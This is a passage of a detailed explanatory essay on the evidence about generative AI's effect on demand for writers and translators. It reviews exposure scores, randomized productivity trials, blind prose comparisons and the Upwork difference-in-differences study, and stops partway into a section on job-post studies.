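# Generative AI and the demand for writers and translators: the evidence since 2022

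## What demand for writing means and how a study measures it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. People quickly began using ChatGPT to write, edit and translate. Since 2023, economists have studied what has happened to the work of people who do these things for a living, and they disagree about which of two outcomes to expect.

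Substitution means that AI does work a client or employer would otherwise have paid a person to do. Augmentation, which many papers call complementarity, means that AI increases what a person can produce while that person still does the job.

Suppose an online kettle shop used to pay a freelance copywriter $100 for a 500-word product page, which took her four hours. If the owner now pastes the kettle's specifications into ChatGPT, fixes two sentences and publishes the page, that is substitution, and the copywriter loses the $100. If the shop still hires her, and she drafts the page with ChatGPT and finishes in two hours, that is augmentation.

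Augmentation doesn't guarantee more work. If AI lets a copywriter write ten pages in twenty hours instead of forty, a shop that still orders ten pages a month buys half as many hours. The copywriter's hours recover only if customers order more pages, which depends on how far the price falls and on the demand elasticity (the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent). In *AI and jobs*, a review of the theory and evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) write that pay can rise when a technology takes over the easy parts of a job, because the remaining work needs a specialist, and tends to fall when it makes the hard parts easy, because more people can do the job.

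Many jobs also combine machine and human work. The shop might generate the page itself and then pay the copywriter $30 to correct it. The trade calls this post-editing, which means paying a person to correct text that a machine wrote or translated. The copywriter no longer drafts the page but still has a contract, so a study that counts contracts would show no change.

Writers and translators work in different markets. Freelance copywriters sell web pages, advertisements and product descriptions by the project. Many translators also freelance, often through agencies, and had been competing with machine translation for years before ChatGPT. Journalism mixes staff reporters with freelancers. Technical and marketing writers are often salaried staff who produce manuals or campaigns alongside meetings and other duties. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) cites official US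 figures for 2023 of roughly 52,000 interpreters and translators, 49,000 writers and authors, 48,000 technical writers, 45,000 reporters and other journalists, and 96,000 editors. These counts come from employers, so they miss most self-employed people, a serious gap for trades with so many freelancers.

### Job posts, contracts, earnings and employment

Much of the evidence comes from online labor platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers for individual projects. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, describe how hiring usually works on Upwork. A client publishes a job post that describes the work and lists its category, such as writing or administrative support, the skills required, and the expected output and timeline. Freelancers send proposals or respond to an invitation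 from the client. The client then hires one or more of them, at a fixed price or by the hour, and a contract begins.

Researchers can measure "demand" at several points along this route, and the answers need not agree.

A job post may not lead to a hire. The number of posts can fall while contracts hold steady, if clients stop advertising and go back to writers they already know. Contracts can also fall without a drop in posts, if clients advertise, look at the proposals, and then decide to try ChatGPT instead.

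Contracts, the projects for which a client hired someone, come closer to what writers care about, but counting them treats a $30 correction job and a $3,000 white paper as equals. Earnings reflect the difference. If every client who used to buy a newly written page now buys a post-edit, the number of contracts stays the same but writers' income drops by more than half. If small jobs vanish and large ones remain, contracts can fall sharply while earnings hardly move. Hui and colleagues therefore track the two separately. They also measure whether a freelancer got any job at all in a given month, because a decline could leave everyone with slightly less work or some people with none.

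Employment, the number of people holding a job, matters mainly for staff writers, and it changes slowly. A publisher that freezes hiring stops posting adverts at once, but its headcount shrinks only as people leave. Massenkoff and McCrory, in a March 2026 study for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warn against reading too much into adverts, because fewer openings in one role may accompany more openings in a related one. They prefer to track unemployment, but acknowledge that a young person who never gets a first job may drop out of the labor force and so never be counted as an unemployed writer.

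None of these four measures is demand in the economist's sense, which is how much clients would buy at each possible price. All four depend on supply as well. Suppose clients sign 1,000 writing contracts a month with 500 freelancers, two each. If another 100 people start offering writing because ChatGPT helps them, and clients still sign 1,000 contracts, the average falls to about 1.7. The average writer then has less work, although clients are buying as much as before. Hui and colleagues say that their estimates cannot separate demand from supply, and the same caution applies to any study that reports outcomes per freelancer.

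### Exposure scores

To look for an effect of AI, a researcher first has to decide which jobs they expect it to affect. Most use an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. The standard scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI.

They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters, and separately the model GPT-4, then gave each task a label. A task is E1, directly exposed, if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. It is E2 if that would take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 if even that would not do it. An occupation's score can then count the exposed tasks in three ways:

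- α is the share of tasks rated E1.
- β is the share rated E1 plus half the share rated E2.
- ζ is the share rated E1 or E2.

β is the one that later studies mostly use. On the human ratings the average occupation scored about 30 percent. Writers and authors scored 82.5 and interpreters and translators 82.4, behind only survey researchers at 84.4. The translators' α was 76.5. A list of seventeen tasks would give exactly these figures if raters marked thirteen as E1, two as E2 and two as E0. For writers ζ was 100, and since β always lies halfway between α and ζ, their α must have been about 65. In other words, raters thought a chatbot alone could halve the time for roughly two thirds of a writer's tasks, and that with added software nothing on the list would be out of reach.

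The high ranking was almost guaranteed because the instructions to raters list writing text to complex instructions, editing existing text and translating between languages as examples of direct exposure. That doesn't make the ranking wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft instead classified 200,000 real conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from 2024. Interpreters and translators ranked highest of all occupations, with writers and authors not far behind. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores individual job adverts, and its most exposed occupations include creative writers, writers and authors, and technical writers.

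Exposure scores are much less reliable for work in general. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the 2023 GPT-4 ratings to recompute how many US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million if E2 tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit and 74.1 million if they get full credit. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. The replication's results were stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work, and the instability was concentrated in supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical tasks. Exposure is therefore a more reliable way to pick out writers than to rank managers.

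The 2023 ratings are also out of date. Raters had to imagine a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and had no information from the past year. Current models can process far longer documents and search the web, so many tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do.

A score measures what is technically possible, so it is not a forecast of job losses. A task that takes half as long is equally consistent with substitution and augmentation in the kettle shop example. Eloundou and colleagues make the same caveat about their own list. The score also doesn't measure how fast clients will adopt the technology, or whether they will care that a person wrote the text.

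### Difference-in-differences

Most studies of writers and AI use some version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group's work after ChatGPT with the change in a less affected group's work over the same period. A simple before-and-after comparison of the affected group would also include the effects of other events in those months. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the method arguably the most popular design of its kind.

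Here is an invented example, with new contracts per month for every 100 freelancers:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers | 50 | 42 | −8 |
| Video editors | 40 | 37 | −3 |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in writers' contracts with the change in a control group, here video editors, which stands in for what would have happened to writers without AI. After ChatGPT's release, writers fell from 50 contracts to 42, and video editors fell from 40 to 37. The method assumes that writers would also have lost 3 contracts without AI, ending at 47. They ended at 42, so the estimated effect is −8 − (−3) = −5 contracts, a drop of about 11 percent from 47. Looking at writers alone would attribute all 8 lost contracts to ChatGPT. Comparing the two groups only after the release would miss the effect, because writers still had 5 more contracts than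 video editors.

The estimate depends on the figure of 47, which nobody observed. It is based on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that without ChatGPT both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. But if companies were cutting marketing budgets that winter and writers would have lost 6 contracts anyway, the right comparison is 44, and ChatGPT accounts for a loss of 2.

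Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the release. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to the same method in epidemiology, treats this check as a minimum requirement, since parallel movement beforehand does not guarantee it afterwards. Researchers can also allow for some departure from parallel trends. One approach in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a survey of the statistical literature, is to assume that any departure after the event was no larger than the largest one before it. If the gap between writers and video editors had never changed by more than 2 contracts over a comparable period before the release, the effect in the example would lie between −3 and −7.

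Frank (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, uses the 2023 exposure scores to argue that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. Writing-intensive occupations rank near the top on those scores, so a decline in demand for writers may have begun before then. A study's estimate can also be misleading if ChatGPT changed the control group's work.

### Why the first studies used freelance platforms

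A salaried writer's job combines many tasks. Even if a model can draft the newsletter, someone still has to attend planning meetings, follow up with the legal department and answer the client. Employment contracts also make these jobs slow to change. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, which summarizes the Upwork research for a general audience, gives this as the reason early effects may not show in ordinary employment statistics. On a freelance platform, a client buys the newsletter separately and can try ChatGPT by not hiring a writer for the next one, without dismissing anyone. As Hui told WashU Olin, the business school where he works, "There is little friction in this marketplace." Whether salaried jobs will later be affected in the same way is a separate question.

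Upwork freelancers have public profiles that list their past jobs, so Hui and colleagues could collect the histories of about 80,000 of them through the site's data interface. They had a working paper out by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

Public profiles show jobs won and money earned, but not job posts that didn't lead to a hire, whether anyone used AI, or work done off the platform. If a client starts emailing its copywriter directly, her Upwork record looks the same as if the client had replaced her with ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research that found limited movement between online and offline work, which makes this less of a problem, though that research dates from 2017.

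## Experiments on writers who use AI

Randomized trials can measure how AI changes a writer's speed and the quality of the text, which platform records don't show. Researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI model, set everyone the same writing tasks and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a trial doesn't need the parallel trends assumption. But the researchers choose the tasks, the pay and the amount of work, so a trial can't show how much work clients would offer a faster writer.

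### Professionals with ChatGPT in early 2023

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports one of the earliest trials, run two to three months after ChatGPT's release. The 453 participants were college-educated professionals recruited online. About a quarter were grant writers or marketers and more than 40 percent were managers, so writing was only part of the job for many participants. Each person did two tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, each designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Participants earned $10, plus up to $14 depending on the quality of their work.

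After the first task, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Three experienced professionals from the participants' occupations graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. They agreed only moderately (the average correlation between two graders was 0.44).

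On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took about 11 minutes less, a saving of 40 percent. Average grades were 3.8 in the control group and 4.5 in the ChatGPT group, a gain of about 18 percent. If anything, these figures understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10 to 20 percent of the control group did.

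ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers. The correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group. With ChatGPT, people who got low grades on the first task gained one or two points on the second and saved about ten minutes. People who got high grades saved as much time, but their grades did not change.

How participants used ChatGPT probably explains much of this. Noy and Zhang took snapshots of each person's text every minute and concluded that "almost everyone submitted lightly edited or unedited ChatGPT output." People who reported editing stayed active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Longer editing didn't bring higher grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output given to the same graders. Two people who hand in the same model's text will get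 similar grades however well each of them writes. Noy and Zhang accept that the result is ambiguous, because ChatGPT replaced most of the participants' effort but also let them finish much sooner.

The tasks suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, generic prose, fitted into a short prompt and required no precise facts. When Noy and Zhang surveyed participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Even so, in another survey two months after the experiment, 42 percent of the ChatGPT group said they had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 percent of the control group.

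### Translators and larger models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested how translators' productivity changes as the models improve. Merali recruited 300 professional translators through Freelancer.com and Fiverr to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The texts included academic abstracts, a question from a parliamentary debate and a passage of literary prose. Each translator did one text without help, then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Merali paid $10 for the set and a $2 bonus for every translation that three professional graders rated at least 6 out of 7 on average.

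Translators working alone took 601 seconds per text and those with a model took 414, a saving of 31 percent. Their average grades were 4.51 and 4.71, respectively. The difference in grades is not statistically significant in the simplest comparison, but it is after adjusting for language and text. Merali's tables imply that only about 108 of the 1,500 translations came from the control group, so the estimate of time saved is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 48 percent.

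The comparison among models uses far more data. Merali ranked them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. For each tenfold increase, translators took 12.3 percent less time, their grades rose by 0.25 points, and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1 percent. As in Noy and Zhang's trial, the weaker group gained more. Translators who were slower than the median on the unaided text cut their time by 21.1 percent per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 percent for the faster half. Merali calls these groups low-skill and high-skill, although some slow translators may just be careful.

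I'd be especially cautious about the earnings figure. Merali paid the same for a translation however long it took, so any minute saved raised the translator's pay per minute. Outside the experiment, an agency that knows its translators use a model can cut its rates. Unaided translation may also be the wrong comparison. Participants rated their familiarity with AI translation tools at 4.15 out of 5, so many of them probably weren't translating from scratch before the experiment.

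### Later trials and harder writing

The 40 percent saving doesn't apply to all writing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, but more than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), researchers rewarded participants for either technical quality or originality. Writers with an AI assistant took 18.6 minutes and writers without one took 20.6, a saving of about 10 percent. The researchers suggest the saving was small because the rewards discouraged people from relying on the AI, and because reading and revising its text took time. The rewards can't be the whole explanation, since the time saved in Noy and Zhang's experiment was much the same when they paid an extra $3 for top grades. But people rewarded for originality have more reason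 to reject the AI's first draft. The 2026 experiment also set a time limit, which left less room for differences in how long people took.

AI also seems to improve some qualities of a text more than others. *Harnessing GPT for enhanced academic writing* reports a three-day trial with 22 early-career social scientists, some of whom could use GPT-4 on their manuscripts. Expert readers found gains in clarity and coherence, but not in originality, methodological rigor, depth of analysis or use of the literature. With so few people, the trial could have missed modest gains in those four qualities.

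Advertising experiments can measure clicks instead of relying on grades. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan in which people wrote ads without AI, with a model that drafted the ad, or with a model that only commented on their own draft. Comments helped non-experts try marketing techniques they wouldn't have thought of. Experts who started from the model's draft did worse than experts without AI, apparently because the draft made their copy more generic. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a 20-day test on the social network X that found no overall difference in clicks between ads by human-AI teams and ads by all-human teams. The ads drew only about 7,500 clicks, so the test could have missed a small difference. The result still matters for employment because the human-AI teams needed fewer people.

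### Blind comparisons of AI and professional prose

The trials above measure what a writer gains from AI. Blind comparisons ask whether a reader would choose the AI's text over the writer's.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programs, with passages by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and the models got the same instructions, which asked for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, though no writer judged their own. The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of cases, according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). General readers chose the AI passage for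 writing quality in 50 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of 30 living authors. The companion paper reports that the experts now preferred the AI passage in 62 percent of cases. General readers favored it more strongly, with an estimated 70 percent chance of choosing it for quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, compared with $25,000 at the rates they paid their writers, though a person would still have to edit the raw text into a book.

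Writers are rarely commissioned to write short imitations of a famous novelist, and the general readers hardly agreed about which passages were better. The models date from 2024, however, and later ones have appealed to general readers without fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. According to the blog post *Problems with AI prose*, the newspaper gave Claude Opus 4.5 a passage by a well-known writer and asked it to write its own version. The human writer had therefore already chosen the subject.

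In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read argues that such quizzes don't measure quality, because readers want to prefer human writing and so choose the passage they guess, often wrongly, that a person wrote. Haverals and Martin (2025) offer some support in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*. They showed 556 people literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, either unlabeled or with true or false labels, and found a consistent bias towards text labeled as human.

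How much this protects writers depends on whether readers know who wrote the text. A novelist's or columnist's name is part of what readers pay for. Shoppers don't look for the author of a kettle's product description, so for that kind of copy the blind result is more relevant to clients.

### Why a faster writer may still lose work

Suppose AI multiplies a writer's output per hour by A, so that each page takes 1/A of the hours it used to. Suppose also that the price of a page falls in step, which leaves the writer's hourly pay unchanged. With a demand elasticity of e, clients buy A^e times as many pages. Hours of paid writing equal pages times hours per page, so they change by a factor of

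A^e × 1/A = A^(e−1)

If e is below 1, hours fall. If it is above 1, they rise.

A 40 percent time saving, as in Noy and Zhang's trial, means each page takes 0.6 of the old time, so A = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If clients buy 1,000 pages a month at $100 each, and each page takes four hours, writers work 4,000 hours a month. With AI, a page takes 2.4 hours and costs $60.

| Demand elasticity (e) | Pages bought at $60 | Hours of paid writing | Change in hours |
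| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 3,098 | −23% |
| 1 | 1,667 | 4,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,152 | 5,164 | +29% |

In the first row, clients buy 29 percent more pages, but writers still lose almost a quarter of their hours. A smaller time saving changes hours less, whether they rise or fall. At e = 0.5, Merali's 31 percent saving would cut hours by about 17 percent, and the 10 percent saving in the 2026 experiment would cut them by about 5 percent.

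None of these trials can be used to estimate e, because the researchers fixed the number of tasks. My guess is that e varies a lot by type of writing. A shop that sells 50 kettle models needs 50 product pages, however cheap they are, while a company that sends marketing emails can always send more. Noy and Zhang think that demand for programming could expand massively if it became cheaper, but are less sure about advertising and communication. They also suggest that demand could shift, because customers may have valued a message partly as a sign of the human effort a company had put into it, and it no longer shows that effort once anyone can generate one.

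The result also depends on the price. If writers still charge $100 a page, clients still buy 1,000 pages, and writers earn the same total in 2,400 hours, 40 percent fewer than before. A writer who keeps all her clients benefits, but the same work now takes fewer writers. If the price instead falls by more than 40 percent, because more people can now produce an acceptable page, hourly pay falls. Later platform studies look at whether clients have begun to pay less for skill.

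### Clients who write the text themselves

The formula assumes that a person is still paid for every page, but clients may write some of the text themselves with the model. If they produce a share s of the pages in the table this way, writers' hours are multiplied by (1 − s) × A^(e−1). With s at one quarter, hours fall by 42 percent at e = 0.5 and by 25 percent at e = 1. At e = 1.5 they fall by 3 percent instead of rising by 29 percent.

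AI may make a writer cheaper, but using AI instead of a writer is even cheaper. In the example, the writer's price falls from $100 to $60. An owner who values her time at $40 an hour and spends half an hour writing the page with AI uses $20 worth of time. The AI itself costs almost nothing. In Merali's translation trial, the AI for nearly 1,400 translations cost less than a dollar in total.

Several results suggest that a client who uses a model without hiring a writer would often get an acceptable page on simple tasks, though this is hard to say for certain. Noy and Zhang's participants, who used GPT-3.5, did not measurably improve the grade of its raw output. In a follow-up trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali (2025) found that models trained with more compute produced better work alone, but the work people produced with them did not improve. Merali attributes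 this to people stopping once the work is good enough. If so, a paid intermediary makes less difference with each generation of models.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the client who works alone. One of the researchers, a computer scientist with no advertising training, picked the best-looking ads from several models' output. In blind comparisons with human-made ads, 59.1 percent of 800 people preferred the AI's. The ads combined text with images, so the result isn't only about writing, and the 800 people seem to have judged just four pairs of ads, one for each persuasion technique. I'd treat the study as a demonstration that an amateur using AI can produce ads people prefer, not as an estimate of how often that happens.

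Longer assignments were harder for models, at least in 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, had experts compare unlabeled work by professionals and AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that took a professional seven hours on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time. The tasks came with full instructions, and the models did worse when the researchers supplied less context.

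Knowledge of a company's products may protect staff writers more than freelancers. The professionals who told Noy and Zhang that ChatGPT didn't know their products were employees who knew those products themselves. A freelance copywriter usually learns about a product from the client's brief, and the client can give the same brief to a model.

Some of the text that clients generate with AI takes no work from writers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments with an online retail platform that used AI for its own marketing content, among other things. It attributes the sales gains largely to personalization on a scale that human writers couldn't have supplied, so much of that text probably replaced nothing. Results varied by use, and AI-written titles for Google ads did not significantly change sales. But a shop owner who used to pay a writer for product pages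 and now generates them herself does take work from a writer. Because she no longer posts a job, a trial of writers can't detect the lost work, but a freelance platform's records might.

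## Writers on Upwork in the five months after ChatGPT

In a study published in *Organization Science* in November 2024, Hui and colleagues used Upwork freelancers' work histories to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in other occupations. Their data run from January 2022 to April 2023, covering eleven months before ChatGPT's release and five after it.

### The sample and the regression

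The ChatGPT analysis covers 79,322 freelancers. Hui and colleagues kept only people who offered services in a single occupation, about 85 percent of the total. They also dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5 percent or more than 500 percent of the average for that person's first five jobs, because some freelancers create fake jobs to build up a history. For each freelancer, they counted the jobs that started each month and added up the pay.

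Most of these people did little work on the platform. In an average month, only 18 percent started a job, and the group as a whole averaged 0.35 jobs and $181 in earnings per person.

Hui and colleagues chose writing as the affected field partly because of its high exposure scores. They also found that "GPT writing" was by far the most common Google search pairing "GPT" with one of Upwork's fields. The comparison group consists of occupations they expected ChatGPT to affect less, such as video editing, data entry and administrative services, according to Brookings. They left out designers and artists, whose work image generators had already affected. They don't list translators among the affected occupations. If translators are in the comparison group, any work translators lost to ChatGPT makes the estimated effect on writers smaller.

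The regression is

Yᵢₜ = β(Postₜ × Tᵢ) + γXᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the work of freelancer i in month t, measured as jobs or earnings.
- Postₜ is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. Tᵢ is 1 for writers, editors and proofreaders and 0 for everyone else. Their product is 1 only for writers after the release, so β is the difference-in-differences estimate.
- αᵢ is a constant for each freelancer, so the regression compares a busy writer with her own earlier record and not with a less busy colleague.
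- δₜ is a constant for each month, which removes anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a quiet December.
- Xᵢₜ holds the freelancer's average feedback score, past earnings and number of previous jobs, and εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

### Jobs and earnings

Hui and colleagues report these effects for writers relative to the comparison group:

| Outcome | Effect | Standard error |
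| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | 0.4 |
| Earnings per month | −5.2% | 1.6 |
| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 points | 0.2 |
| Jobs, among those who started at least one | −4.7% | 1.1 |
| Earnings, among those who started at least one | −5.1% | 3.3 |

All but the last are statistically significant. The two groups moved similarly in the months before the release, and the gap between them grew in the months afterward.

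In three checks by Hui and colleagues, the estimated fall in writers' earnings varied in size but not direction. It was 7.4 percent when they matched writers with similar freelancers in other occupations, and 9.5 percent when they compared writers with the same writers a year earlier to rule out seasonal patterns. Without the control variables, it was 3.5 percent and no longer statistically significant. Whether to include those controls is debatable because ChatGPT could have changed two of them. For example, a writer who lost work in January would have a shorter job history by March.

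### Why 2 percent is probably too small

The headline figure doesn't mean that writers got 2 percent fewer jobs. Economists often take the logarithm of an outcome to read the results as percentages, but zero has no logarithm, and most freelancers had zero jobs in most months. Hui and colleagues instead used the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)). *Elasticities and the Inverse Hyperbolic Sine Transformation* (Wichman and Bellemare, 2019) explains that this function approximates the logarithm and allows zeros. The approximation is good for large numbers but poor for numbers like 0, 1 and 2.

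The other results in the table give a better idea of the loss. At the sample's average workload, 18 of every 100 freelancers start a job in a typical month, and together they start 35 jobs. If 1.2 fewer people find work and the remaining 16.8 each get 4.7 percent fewer jobs, the total falls to about 31, a drop of 11 percent. Hui and colleagues describe the 1.2 points as roughly a 10 percent drop from the baseline, which implies that about 12 percent of writers started a job in a typical month, not 18 percent. With that baseline, the total drop is 14 percent.

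A Poisson regression in the paper's appendix also shows a decline. This is a standard model for counts that needs no transformation. The coefficient is −0.154, which normally means a fall of about 14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 percent.

The earnings figure has a similar problem. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) shows that estimates from such transformations depend on the units of the outcome. Multiplying the outcome by a constant *a* changes the estimate by about ln(*a*) times the effect on the chance of having any earnings. If Hui and colleagues had counted earnings in cents, the estimated fall would have been about 10.7 percent instead of 5.2 percent, even though writers would have lost the same amount of money. The published percentages are therefore hard to compare with those from other studies.

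### Image generators as a check

Something other than ChatGPT, such as cuts to marketing budgets, could have hurt writers that winter. To check, Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists after the release of two image generators, DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Midjourney in July 2022. These freelancers' jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent. Because these losses came at a different time and to different workers, coincidence is a less likely explanation for both declines.

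The image-generator test also has a cleaner comparison group, because image generators do little for people who don't make images. ChatGPT can help with some of the work in nearly every occupation on Upwork, so Hui and colleagues regard their ChatGPT estimates as a lower bound.

The near-identical results for writers and designers are weaker evidence than they look. In the August 2023 version of the paper, Hui and colleagues put the falls for image work at 3.7 and 9.4 percent. The published analysis uses about a third fewer monthly observations. Its Poisson regression for image work gives a fall in jobs of about 5 percent, but the standard error is too large for the result to be informative. The test makes it less likely that a coincidence explains the writers' losses, but it helps little in estimating their size.

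### Did top freelancers lose more?

One might expect the best writers to be the safest. To find out, Hui and colleagues added a term to the regression that lets the effect vary with a measure of quality, Q. The effect of ChatGPT on a writer is then β + θQ, and a negative θ means that writers with a higher Q lost more. They tried six measures:

| Measure of quality | θ for jobs | θ for earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
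| Number of past jobs | −0.002 | −0.015 |
| Past earnings | −0.005\* | −0.017 |
| Skill level of past jobs | −0.012\* | −0.027 |
| "Top Rated" badge | −0.024\* | −0.087\* |
| Hourly rate | −0.010\* | −0.043\* |
| Success rate | −0.028\* | −0.107\* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The measures use different scales, so the rows aren't comparable with each other.

All twelve numbers are negative, and eight are significant. Hui and colleagues interpret the row for past earnings to mean that each additional 1 percent of past earnings brought further falls of 0.5 percent in jobs and 1.7 percent in monthly income. Hui repeated the claim in *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

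This can't be literally right. A writer who had earned 10 percent more than a colleague would have lost a further 5 percent of her jobs, more than twice the average effect of 2 percent. One who had earned twice as much would have lost a further 50 percent. Past earnings on a freelance platform vary by much more than a factor of two, so the average could only be 2 percent if low earners had gained a huge number of jobs.

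The mistake appears to be a factor of 100. Hui and colleagues transformed both jobs and past earnings, so θ is roughly the percentage change in jobs for each 1 percent increase in past earnings. The table therefore implies that 1 percent more past earnings went with a further fall of 0.005 percent in jobs and 0.017 percent in income. The paper's estimate of β in this regression is 0.008, which gives a predicted fall in jobs of about 1.8 percent for a writer with $100 in past earnings, 3.0 percent for one with $1,000 and 4.2 percent for one with $10,000. These figures are consistent with an average of 2 percent and with the August 2023 version, in which writers with above-median past earnings lost an additional 1.2 percent of jobs, though that difference was only weakly significant.

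Even this modest gap may partly reflect how much work each group had before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT took a tenth of everyone's jobs, a writer who used to start a job every two months would lose one every 20 months, and a writer who started one every ten months would lose one every 100 months. The busier writer's monthly average would fall five times as much, and so would the transformed measure. Past earnings, badges and success rates all tend to be higher for people who work more often. This problem affects the hourly rate less, and its coefficients are also negative. But Hui and colleagues could see hourly rates, badges and success rates only as they stood in April 2023, when ChatGPT could already have affected them.

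Hui and colleagues offer three possible explanations for larger losses at the top, and their data can't separate them:

- Top freelancers may do different kinds of jobs, which AI can replace more easily.
- Weaker freelancers may have been more likely to adopt AI and so gained more from it. This would fit Noy and Zhang's trial, where ChatGPT helped weaker writers most.
- Top freelancers charged more per job and didn't lower their prices significantly after ChatGPT's release, so clients could save the most by replacing them.

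The difference matters for forecasting because clients were still paying people if weaker writers caught up by using AI, but some may have stopped paying anyone if they thought the price was too high. Later evidence in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) suggests that price did come to matter more to clients in exposed occupations.

The claim that top freelancers were hurt most was stated more confidently as it spread. In August 2023, Hui and Reshef told WashU Olin that the results on skill were suggestive, not definitive, and the published paper also calls them suggestive. But the INFORMS press release says that top performers were "hit hardest," and the Brookings article says that skilled freelancers were disproportionately affected. The data support only the weaker claim that a strong record didn't protect writers.

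### What the profiles leave out

Hui and colleagues collected the profiles once, in April 2023, so the data omit writers who had closed their accounts by then, along with the jobs they did in 2022. If writers closed their accounts more often than other freelancers after ChatGPT's release, the study understates their losses. The data also exclude freelancers whose profiles don't appear in Upwork's search, and Hui and colleagues have no estimate of how many there are. Upwork currently hides an established freelancer's profile after two years without earnings. If the same rule applied in 2023, it would have hidden few writers who lost their work after ChatGPT, so the data would mainly be missing people who closed or hid their own accounts.

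The profiles also leave out work done off the platform and adverts that didn't lead to a hire. Hui and colleagues looked up the adverts for jobs that freelancers in the sample took, but about half of those adverts were private.

Hui and colleagues conclude that generative AI was a net substitute for workers in the short run. Substitution is a plausible explanation for the fall, but their design can't establish this because it doesn't separate lower demand from a larger supply of writers. The number of adverts would be better evidence of what clients wanted.

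## Which writing jobs clients stopped posting

Hui and colleagues tracked freelancers, but three other studies counted job posts, which clients write before any freelancer bids. Post counts are a weaker measure of how much work writers got, since clients on one of the platforms awarded only about a quarter of the jobs they posted.

### Writing compared with data entry, video and audio

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, analyzed nearly 1.4 million posts that appeared on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Clients there tag each post with the skills they need, such as "copywriting" or "Excel." An algorithm called the Louvain method found groups of tags that tend to appear in the same posts, and the researchers assigned each post to the group that matched most of its tags. They used eight of these groups, in three categories:

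- Automation-prone: writing, engineering, and software, app and web development.
- Manual-intensive: data entry, video services and audio services.
- Image-generating: graphic design and 3D modeling, which they studied separately.

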